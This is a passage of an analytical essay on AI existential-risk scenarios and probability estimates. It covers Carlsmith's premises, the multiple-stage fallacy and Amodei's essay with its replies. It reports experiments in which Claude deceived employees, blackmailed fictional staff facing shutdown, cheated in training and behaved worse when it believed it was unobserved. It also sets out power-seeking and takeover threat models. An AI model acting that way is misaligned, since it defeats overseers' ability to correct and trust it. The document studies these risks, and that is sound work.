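Other arguments give reasons for worry without describing a scenario. One is that AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts tend to bring large risks. Another is that the typical expert in several relevant groups gives human extinction or a similar loss of power a probability between 0.4% and 5%. According to a footnote, the ten arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. AI Impacts' companion page, *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, has only four scenarios (malign agents, bad human actors, accidents with powerful new technologies, and destructive competition) and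 lists expert opinion and large impacts separately, as evidence that supports no particular scenario.

AI Impacts also tested the arguments on about 570 Americans in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment before and after reading one argument. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The researchers included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. Although the survey was small and informal, it is a good reason not to choose the entries in a list by how persuasive people find them.

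Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, supposes that the arrival of highly capable AI has gone very badly and sorts the ways that could have happened into five families: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a few people taking power in a democracy, a shift of world power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and no single cause stands out. Barak allows the families to overlap, and separates them partly because a safeguard against one can make another worse. Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, but guesses that a bad one would be a hot mess.

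The outcomes on Barak's list vary in severity. Barak would consider it very bad if China were the dominant power, but that would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. The list is too broad for a question about existential risk, though it is reasonable for one about what could go very wrong for the United States.

A list can use several of these divisions, but only one can determine what counts as an entry. Since each entry is supposed to be enough for the outcome, it makes sense to define the outcome first and then list complete routes to it. Source and pace are useful labels for the routes afterwards. The arguments are reasons to believe in a route, and each route may have several.

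### One story from beginning to end

Sienicki and Sienicki's pathway-and-barrier approach is a way of writing out such a route. At each stage, the writer has to say what carries the harm forward and which barrier should have stopped it.

Suppose most of the electricity companies on a continent balance supply and demand with AI agents built on the same model. The initiating event is a routine update that gives every agent the same fault. During an unusual cold spell, they all disconnect power lines they should have kept connected. Nobody has attacked anything, and no system has sought power. Testing was the barrier, and it failed because it didn't cover such weather.

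Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways the harm then spreads. Many grids fail together because they share a fault, and failures also spread from one system to another, since telephones need electricity, fuel deliveries need telephones, and hospitals need fuel. Models of interdependent networks show that coupled networks can be more fragile than the same networks on their own, though someone would have to check that real infrastructure has the dependencies the models assume. The dependencies also form a loop, because engineers need telephones to organise the repairs that would get the telephones working again.

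The operators can simply switch the agents off, which would be enough in many settings. In this story it fails because the companies no longer employ people who can run a grid by hand, and because the backup control rooms rely on the same telephone network. The blackout illustrates the distinction Sienicki and Sienicki draw between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off the agents prevents further bad decisions but doesn't restore the power.

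Let the blackout last for months and kill several million people. By most definitions this is a catastrophe, but it is not yet an existential one. For that, recovery has to fail too, and the story has to reach at least one of three final outcomes:

- **Extinction.** Nobody is left alive. But people live all over the world, and many of them depend very little on that continent's electricity.
- **Irreversible collapse.** The survivors never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. A slow recovery doesn't show this, and neither does having failed to recover after twenty years.
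- **Permanent disempowerment.** Humans survive but lose their influence over the future for good. They might hand AI systems emergency powers to run the reconstruction, but people can often take back powers they have handed over.

So the story ends in a terrible disaster from which humanity recovers. To count it as an existential risk, an author has to add something, perhaps a nuclear war that starts in the confusion, or a reason why nobody could ever revoke the emergency powers. Each addition needs its own support, and evidence about software faults or fragile grids provides none. This is the most common gap in pluralist cases. Accidents, cyberattacks and studies of infrastructure provide real evidence for the early stages, and it is easy to assume that the last step is equally well supported, when there is hardly any evidence for it.

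Sienicki and Sienicki put the gap into a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability of avoiding every existential outcome given that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 4% and humanity would avoid all three outcomes in 95% of such cases. The first term is then 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%. The second term covers existential outcomes that happen without the catastrophe, above all through a gradual handover of decisions that people eventually can't reverse. If the second term is 0.5%, the total is 0.7%, and most of the risk comes from outcomes that don't involve the catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give real estimates.

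The formula also shows that judging safeguards by Q alone can mislead. The 4% consists of 3.8 percentage points in which humanity recovers and 0.2 in which it doesn't. If better fallback systems prevented most of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the others, leaving 0.8 and 0.1, the existential risk from this branch would halve, but Q would fall from 95% to about 89% because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes would be unrecoverable.

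The middle stages can be measured, even though nobody can run an experiment on extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it after detecting it, and how often a disrupted service recovers. For the blackout, a grid company could plant the fault in a simulator, cut the telephones, and see whether the night shift can restore power by hand. If crews at most companies managed it within a day, the third stage would fail and the story should come off the list, or at least move well down it. If they didn't, that would support the third stage but provide almost no evidence for the fifth. Recovery from a local outage is also poor evidence about recovery from a continental one, because in a local outage help can come from outside.

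### Amodei's case for many odd failures

Dario Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a case for taking AI risk seriously need not rely on any particular story of how catastrophe would happen. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

The essay begins by imagining that around 2027, 50 million people appear in a data centre, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten actions for every one of ours. A national security adviser would have five worries: what these geniuses want, whether terrorists could use them, whether a dictator or a company could use them to seize power, whether the geniuses would wreck the economy by competing in it peacefully, and what else such rapid change might destabilise. The essay as a whole is therefore pluralist, but the dispute it set off concerns the first worry, which Amodei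 calls autonomy risk.

Amodei rejects two positions on whether AI systems will go rogue. The first is that they can't, because developers train them to do as people ask. Years of evidence of models deceiving, cheating and behaving in ways nobody intended contradict this. The second is that sufficiently capable systems will inevitably seek power, because training on a great variety of tasks teaches them that gaining power helps with most tasks, and they then apply that lesson to the real world at humanity's expense.

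Amodei objects that this treats "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as if it were a proof. People who build these systems have found it very hard to predict what a model will generalise from its training. Thorstad makes a related objection to the inference that a system will seek power because power is useful, but Amodei's objection comes from experience with models and is about their psychology. According to Amodei, the argument assumes a system with a single narrow goal that picks whatever means will serve it. Anthropic's research suggests that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from the human writing they first learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

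Amodei replaces the argument from inevitability with what the essay calls a more moderate and more robust version. Training produces strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and the damage they can do grows with the system's capability. A model might rebel because it has read so many stories about AIs rebelling. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humans deserve extermination for how they treat animals. It might decide that it is in a video game and must defeat everyone else to win, or develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. It might even be power-hungry by character, as some people are, without having reasoned that power is useful. Amodei claims that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together are a plausible recipe for existential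 danger, but doesn't claim that any of these examples will happen.

Three of Anthropic's experiments support the pluralist case. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. When they told it that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge, and other companies' models often did the same. In the third experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway and then became destructive in other ways. Amodei's interpretation is that Claude had concluded it was a bad person. Researchers fixed the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome in those environments. This is Amodei's best example, because no general theory of incentives would predict that permission to cheat makes a model behave better.

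Amodei responds to the objection that such experiments are artificial by arguing that real training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. He also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as others hope, because companies use similar training methods and perhaps only a few underlying models, so their systems could fail together. Testing before release offers little reassurance either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. Amodei concludes that misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but that the risk is real and justifies significant sacrifices.

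### The replies

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the description of the pessimists a straw man and quotes Yudkowsky to explain why. Yudkowsky says writers used the example of a system that wants only paperclips because it is easy to explain, and that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz adds that an agent guided by virtues or rules would also see the good in having more power. He expects the psychological complexity of current models to disappear as they overcome their limitations.

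Some pessimists don't think the straw man charge is fair. A system with many goals may satisfy most of them with few resources and then devote nearly everything else to the one that is hardest to satisfy, and so behave much as if it had a single narrow goal. On this view, pessimists argued at length for the conclusion that AI would behave single-mindedly, and Amodei was wrong to call it a hidden assumption.

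Another reply is that Amodei accuses the pessimists of relying on a clean theory, but his own rebellious personas and imaginary video games look like an over-detailed story about how power-seeking might arise in today's models. These critics add that the story is convenient for Anthropic, because its failures are of a kind the company is equipped to catch. In their view, the general argument is about which plans work and never depended on the latest Claude's personality. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* likewise argues that we should expect superintelligence to be ruthless by default, while granting that humans and current language models appear to be evidence against this.

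Amodei's defenders answer with the example of a programming agent. It might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software and still only write the software, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists. The argument depends on whether very capable systems will keep working from trained habits like this or will increasingly search for whatever plan achieves the result. Humans do both. Experts in most crafts work from habit, but reaching the Moon required people to search for a plan that would work.

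The charge of too much detail seems to me mistaken if it is aimed at the conclusion. Each of Amodei's examples is very specific and improbable, but he claims only that something of the sort may happen, and adding examples can't make that less probable. The second half of the reply is stronger. If the general argument is right about systems far more capable than today's, facts about the personas of present models don't refute it, and Amodei has shown only that it isn't yet proved.

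A further difficulty, which neither side dwells on, is that Amodei's odd failures all have the same cause. Developers can't reliably predict or control what training produces. If they learned to, the rebellious model, the paranoid one and the one in the video game would all disappear. Described this way, Amodei's argument also relies on a single mechanism, poor control over training, where the pessimists rely on instrumental convergence. His mechanism is weaker and more believable, and it can be tested against evidence. Barak observes that current models' failures usually stay close to the task. The models take a shortcut, or ignore a limit in their eagerness to finish, but they mostly don't pretend to do one job while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal. If this remained true as models became more capable, it would count against the extermination scenarios, but much less against scenarios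 in which a system does great damage through zeal for its task.

### Testing whether two stories are distinct

Removing a mechanism to see whether the story still holds works as a test when the mechanism is known. When comparing two stories, it helps to ask whether someone can block one without blocking the other, whether they share premises, and whether different evidence bears on them.

| Pair of stories | Blocking one alone | Shared premises | Evidence | Result |
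|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dominates us as a superior "species"; competent agents pursue bad goals | Hard: systems with goals compatible with human welfare would end both | Superior ability brings control | Partly different: the history of other species, and the training of AI | One story with two arguments |
| A model rebels because of science fiction; a model thinks it is in a video game | Possible: changing the fiction in the training data affects only the first | Training creates a lasting, destructive trait that testing misses | Partly different | Two variants under one premise |
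| A terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen; institutions hand over decisions and can't take them back | Easy: screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing about the second | Little beyond capable AI | Almost entirely different | Two stories |

Each comparison can mislead when used alone. A ban on advanced AI would block every story in the table, whether or not the stories are distinct, so a comparison of what would block them has to use the narrowest measure that would work for each. Every story also assumes that AI becomes very capable, so a comparison of premises should record only those that a reasonable person might reject. Comparing evidence can mislead because two arguments can draw on different facts and still lead to the same event, as in the first pair.

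Intermediate results like the second pair's are common. It is probably best to keep both variants, since they may need different safeguards, and to write their shared premise once above them. Anyone who doubts that premise can then see how much of the list depends on it.

### Vague entries, double counting and catch-alls

The argument from large impacts is a good example of a vague entry. AI Impacts itself lists the objection that producing electricity worldwide has enormous impacts compared with stopping, yet nobody calls electricity companies an existential risk for that reason. Vagueness about strength does as much harm. One respondent to the AI Impacts poll complained that the list didn't separate "existential risk is possible" from "existential risk is likely", and had often answered no to the second. Each entry should come with at least a rough estimate of its probability, because otherwise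 two readers can agree with it and mean different things.

Double counting usually results from the choice of headings. A list with entries for "competition", "misaligned AI" and "cyberattack" may contain the same event three times, once under its cause, once under the fault in the system and once under the method. Writing out each entry as a complete route to catastrophe quickly exposes the repetition, because the three routes share the same middle steps. A reader who missed the footnote to AI Impacts' ten arguments would think they described far more danger than four scenarios do.

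The catch-all is harder to deal with, because there are good reasons for having one. Accidents often happen in ways that nobody listed, and a list without an entry for the unforeseen implies that its author has thought of everything. But Barak's hot mess combines "none of the above" and "all of the above", and these need different treatment. "None of the above" is an admission of ignorance. It can have a probability, but an author shouldn't treat each new AI incident as support for it, because no particular bad news confirms it.

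"All of the above" could be told as a specific story, and Barak sketches one. People blame AI for job losses, public opinion sours, and data centre construction slows, leaving computing power scarce and concentrated among rich customers. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and withdraws new models from general use, so that the most powerful systems run only inside laboratories and security agencies. China begins a secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Barak offers this as a rough outline of one possibility among many, but unlike the category it illustrates, it could turn out to be wrong. For example, it would fail if a serious attack occurred and the government left new models on general release. The story also ends with a first strike, so it still needs an explanation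 of why humanity never recovers from the war.

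## Estimating an argument whose steps must all hold

Failure stories and the argument from instrumental convergence both depend on a series of steps that must all hold, so estimating the probability of either means multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the best-known attempt to do this for AI, estimated the risk at about 5%. Critics have since debated whether the evidence or the method made the figure so low.

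### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they plan with a reasonably accurate understanding of what follows from gaining or losing power over people. Every premise is about what happens by 2070.

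| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
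| Damage: some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and that the world might react in time.

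Carlsmith treats the result as uncertain. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false.

In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, which he also rounds to 5%. Strictly, this is too low, because the three premises hold whenever all six do, so the shorter argument can't be less probable than the longer one. The gap is half a percentage point and probably comes from rounding, but it shows how coarse the inputs are.

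In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, but Carlsmith later explained his reasons. His earlier estimates were a 65% chance that such systems would be built and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which together imply about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if the systems are built. He did not expect to feel that safe when facing a machine that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion.

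### Bringing the chain up to late 2026

Two of the six figures now look much too low. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, they compete hard to make them more capable, and more than forty years remain before the deadline. Feasibility and incentives are therefore close to certain, although a war or a global ban could still intervene, and some other kind of AI might turn out to do the same work better. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest alone gives

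0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10%.

The 2021 estimate may have been sound despite this doubling. Carlsmith's figures implied a 52% chance that both premises would hold, which would raise the risk to about 10%, and a 48% chance that at least one would fail, which would remove this particular danger. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. When you pass that point without seeing a sign, your risk rises to 10%, and you could have predicted that it probably would.

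In principle, learning that feasibility and incentives hold shouldn't change the other four figures, since Carlsmith assumed both when he chose them. But a forecaster in 2026 also knows that capable agents arrived early in the period, which training method produced them, and how they have behaved.

The early arrival mostly raises the probabilities of the later steps. It leaves researchers less time to solve alignment (Carlsmith had observed that fifty years is a long time to make progress) and more years before 2070 in which the damage and disempowerment could happen. Nate Soares writes in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review with Carlsmith's replies, that he would give humanity much better odds if such systems came after 2070. Carlsmith was also considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because a world that fails to prevent a trillion dollars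 of damage may also fail to prevent disempowerment.

Evidence about AI systems' behaviour could raise or lower these probabilities. The probability for alignment difficulty should fall if training against power-seeking works as well as Carlsmith thought it might, but rise if that training mainly teaches systems to hide what they are doing. If the probabilities for alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment become 50%, 75% and 50%, the total is about 18%. If they become 30%, 50% and 30%, it is about 4%. The 10% total comes from changing only two numbers, so anyone who wants a current estimate has to reconsider the other four.

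### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard criticism of such estimates comes from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

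Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people multiply unconditional probabilities. In one example, a jar contains jelly beans of a single colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The probability that the first hundred beans drawn are all blue is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, all the others must be. Multiplying together each bean's unconditional one in three chance of being blue would instead give a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

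People who know that they should condition can still update too little. Imagining that Trump has won four stages changes your view of the race less than watching him win them. Suppose that companies and governments are equally likely to handle AI carelessly or carefully, and that each of four steps towards a catastrophe has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 30% chance if they are careful. At the outset, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 13%. But each step that happens is evidence of carelessness, so the conditional probabilities rise from 60% to 75%, 84% and 88%, and the correct probability of all four steps happening is 33%. A forecaster who remembers to condition but raises the later figures only to 65%, 70% and 70% gets 19%.

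The remaining complaints are about the choice of steps. Some routes to the outcome may skip some of the steps, which would make the product too low even if every figure in it is right. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

Soares thinks this is largely what happened to Carlsmith. A forecaster who tries to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% in three steps and 69% in six, and he suspected that the longer version had misled him too. A longer chain should give a somewhat lower figure, since it describes a narrower scenario. But Soares had given the incentives step 100%, so the chance that alignment is hard should have been the same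 in both versions, but he gave it 95% in one and 90% in the other.

The bias can run in either direction, because it lowers the estimate for whichever outcome the forecaster splits into steps. Soares splits survival into three conditions, which are that humanity has twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. At 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that none of the three is strictly necessary, since humanity might survive with less time, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. That seems right, and critics make the same objection to his own premises. Carlsmith can defend those better, since nearly any story in which AI systems disempower humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage along the way. He concedes that some catastrophes could happen even if the incentives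 and alignment premises were false, but doubts that they make up close to half of the risk.

### Replies to the charge of fallacy

Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probabilities had been conditional from the start, as a footnote explained, and he had looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none that mattered. For example, he gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and simulating it, a chance of less than 0.1%. He was not a motivated sceptic, because he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He conceded that conditioning on several surprises is very hard, and that this is a reason to take such models less seriously. An early version of his model also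 had so many entries for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure, which he corrected after readers pointed it out.

Kaufman defends the method more generally by pointing to businesses, which predict how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step from the first click to the purchase. This works much better than guessing the final figure, but a business can measure each step on thousands of visitors, and nobody can do that for the disempowerment of humanity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post offers a closer comparison, saying that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, regularly broke questions into stages when they could not simply look up the rates.

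Later writers have objected to the word "fallacy". The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any mistakes lie in the inputs. The name makes it easy to dismiss an estimate for having six stages without showing which stage is wrong.

Counting the stages can't settle the matter either, because some claims do have many parts. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone estimating the probability of that should multiply across its parts. An argument for AI catastrophe has at least two separate parts (someone builds the systems, and they then cause a catastrophe), and Carlsmith thinks three is close to the minimum. If an underlying factor makes several steps more likely together, he would make that factor a separate premise. In Silver's forecast, that premise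 might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner".

### Correlations between reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probability estimates. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) links to twelve of the reviews. Their overall estimates range from Thorstad's one in five million to Soares's more than 77%.

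Reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others. An analysis that left out one reviewer with unclear figures found positive correlations in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises. This is weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be, because each premise belongs to five pairs. The pattern doesn't depend only on the reviewers at the extremes, Thorstad and Soares. Without them, the correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is still about 0.7 across nine reviewers.

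The correlations between the reviewers' estimates don't show that the premises are strongly dependent. Suppose one forecaster thinks each of two coins has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another thinks each has a 20% chance. Their estimates for the first coin correlate perfectly with their estimates for the second, yet both may be sure that neither coin affects the other. The reviewers' figures could correlate in the same way because some reviewers are more pessimistic than others, or have more faith in institutions. Carlsmith also asked for conditional probabilities, so the reviewers' numbers should already account for any dependence they saw between the premises.

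The correlations do matter to a reader who can't tell which reviewer to believe. If each of the two forecasters has a 50% chance of being right, each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but the chance of two heads is (0.64 + 0.04)/2, or 34%, rather than 25%. A first head makes the forecaster who expected heads more credible, which makes a second head more likely. The premises are linked for the reader in the same way, because the probability of each depends on whose view of the world is right. Carlsmith makes a similar point in his reply to Soares. He sees little connection in the world between how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to align, and his best candidate for a link is the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

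It is therefore better to multiply each reviewer's figures first and then weigh the products. Averaging the reviewers' figures for each premise and multiplying the averages discards the dependence between premises. As the early premises come true, the reviewers who expected them deserve more weight on the later ones, though not much more if everyone had expected them.

### A procedure for checking a chain

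In a recent review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. This is the product of the probabilities given to five steps: someone builds superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training fails to align them (30%), better methods fail too (30%), nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40%), and the systems are able to defeat humanity (80%). Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the estimate in detail.

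The probability of each step should be conditional on the earlier ones, which means asking what else would probably be true in a world where those had happened. If ordinary training has failed to align superintelligent agents, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, and the better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%. The blogger says that the figures are already conditional, but also appeals to "the outside view on each step", meaning a general sense of how uncertain such claims tend to be. Harms illustrates the problem with a case where humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. A 99% chance of survival may feel modest for any one year, but it implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century, even though the calculation uses no evidence about AI.

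The next step is to look for routes to catastrophe that the argument omits. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two covers these, but only if they involve power-seeking. The blogger's chain leaves out the possibility that people could use an obedient superintelligence to commit some atrocity, which the blogger separately puts at 8%, three times the total for the whole chain. Harms adds that most systems might be aligned while a single rogue one held humanity hostage, and that people might lose power gradually without any near miss to alarm them.

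Adding ten percentage points to every step in the blogger's chain raises the total to about 7%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 0.7%. Few people could defend choosing 30% over 40% for any of these steps, so the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of ten even if everyone accepts the steps themselves. Alex Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues from the same arithmetic that low-risk worlds are more likely than intuition suggests, because one low number anywhere in a chain makes the product low. This is correct, but it doesn't by itself reduce the risk. If the correct probability for each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are low, but someone who doesn't know which is correct should use their average, 25%.

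The final step is to compare the product with a direct estimate. One reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* restated its 5% estimate as 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and thought that was far too confident. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. A direct estimate isn't necessarily better, because a single number can obscure how many things have to go wrong.

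The largest such comparison is in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023). Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. Their median estimates were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. These multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate of the probability that all six hold was 1%.

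Part of the gap may come from the use of medians. If one person gives two premises probabilities of 40% and 90%, a second gives 90% and 40%, and a third gives 40% for both, the median for each premise is 40% and the product of the medians is 16%. But the three people's own products are 36%, 36% and 16%, with a median of 36%. To find out whether the superforecasters also conditioned too little, one would have to compare each forecaster's product with that forecaster's direct estimate.

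Someone who accepted the median estimate for every premise and also believed the 1% would have to revise at least one of these figures. Raising the catastrophe premise from 40% to Carlsmith's 95% would bring the product only to 0.5%. Reaching 1% by changing the disempowerment premise alone would require raising it from 5% to about 24%. If a one in four chance that humanity permanently loses control, given a trillion dollars of damage, still seems far too high, then the 1% is the figure to lower.

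## Estimating a list of failure stories when any one is enough

A pluralist case contains several chains like Carlsmith's, each with its own probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The overall risk is the probability that at least one chain ends in catastrophe. Five stories with the same individual probabilities can amount to a small risk or a large one, depending on how they are related.

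### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose a list has five failure stories, each with a probability of 10%.

| How the stories are related | Probability that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| They always happen together | 10% |
| A common cause links them | 26% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| No two of them can both happen | 50% |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9⁵, calculated as in the garden gates example. The first and last rows are the limits because, however the stories are related, the total can't be lower than the probability of the most likely story or higher than the sum of all the probabilities. An author who doesn't know how the stories are related can still report that range.

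Adding the 10% estimates to get 50% is correct if each is the probability that this particular story is the one that ends humanity, because humanity can go extinct only once. If each is instead the probability that the story would end in extinction if nothing else caused it first, adding them counts some possible futures twice. Two authors with identical lists could therefore reach different totals because they define the probabilities differently.

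For the 26%, let the common cause be fierce competition between AI developers, with a probability of 20%. If it occurs, each story has a 42% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 2% chance. Under either condition, the stories are otherwise independent. Each still has a probability of 10% overall, because 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10. But the chance of at least one is about 93% with fierce competition (1 − 0.58⁵) and a little under 10% without it (1 − 0.98⁵), so the total is

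0.2 × 0.934 + 0.8 × 0.096 = 0.264, or about 26%.

The total is lower than 41% because the common cause makes the disasters tend to happen together. The expected number of disasters is 0.5 with or without it. With it, futures with fierce competition average about two disasters each (5 × 0.42 = 2.1), and a second disaster in the same future doesn't raise the probability of at least one.

An estimator can reach the same answer by estimating how likely each story is if none of the earlier ones happens. The first has a 10% chance. If it doesn't happen, competition is probably milder than feared, so the second has a 7.2% chance, and the next three have 5.2%, 4.0% and 3.2%. Multiplying the chances that each story doesn't happen gives 0.9 × 0.928 × 0.948 × 0.960 × 0.968, or about 0.736, so the chance that at least one happens is again about 26%. Each story that fails to happen makes the next one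 less likely, whereas each step that happens in a chain towards catastrophe makes the next one likelier. A forecaster who forgets to condition on the earlier stories failing will therefore overestimate the list's total.

Finding a common cause can raise the total. Dependence lowers it only if the individual probabilities stay the same, and they often don't. Suppose an author assumes that developers will be careful, and so gives each story 2% and the list about 10%. If the author then learns that there is a one in five chance of fierce competition, the estimate for each story should rise to 10% and the total to 26%. Correlation between the stories is still a good objection to the 41%, but discovering its cause can also be the author's reason for worrying.

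Wrongly assuming that the stories are independent causes the largest errors in long lists. Twenty independent stories at 10% each give an 88% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the stories share fierce competition as a common cause, the chance is 47%. Futures with fierce competition contribute 20 percentage points of that, and in those futures some catastrophe is already practically certain, so further stories add almost nothing. The total also depends more on the common cause than on any single story. In the list of five, ruling out one story lowers the total from 26% to 24%, while halving the probability of fierce competition lowers it to 18%.

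### Common-cause failure in engineering

Reliability engineers met this problem in systems that stop only when the backups fail too. They install spare pumps and backup generators so that one failure won't stop a plant, but a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad maintenance manual, can disable the spares along with the original. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 report on American nuclear power.

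*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extreme cases for AI safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together one time in ten, so they protect no better than a single safeguard.

Engineers usually work between these extremes by using the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Suppose each of the ten safeguards fails 10% of the time and the beta factor is 5%. A shared cause then disables all ten in 5% of 10% of cases, or one in 200. That is fifty million times as often as if the safeguards failed independently, even though 95% of each safeguard's failures have nothing to do with the others. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, experts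 estimate the beta factor by scoring a checklist about a system's design and operation.

If a story's safeguards share a cause of failure, the story is more likely, because all of them have to fail for it to happen. But a cause shared by several stories lowers the probability that at least one of them happens, for any given set of individual probabilities, because the stories then tend to happen together. Fierce competition could have both effects, by leading a developer to skip both its tests and its monitoring and by making several stories likely in the same futures. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that accident research can be applied to existential risk only if the analysis accounts for these dependencies.

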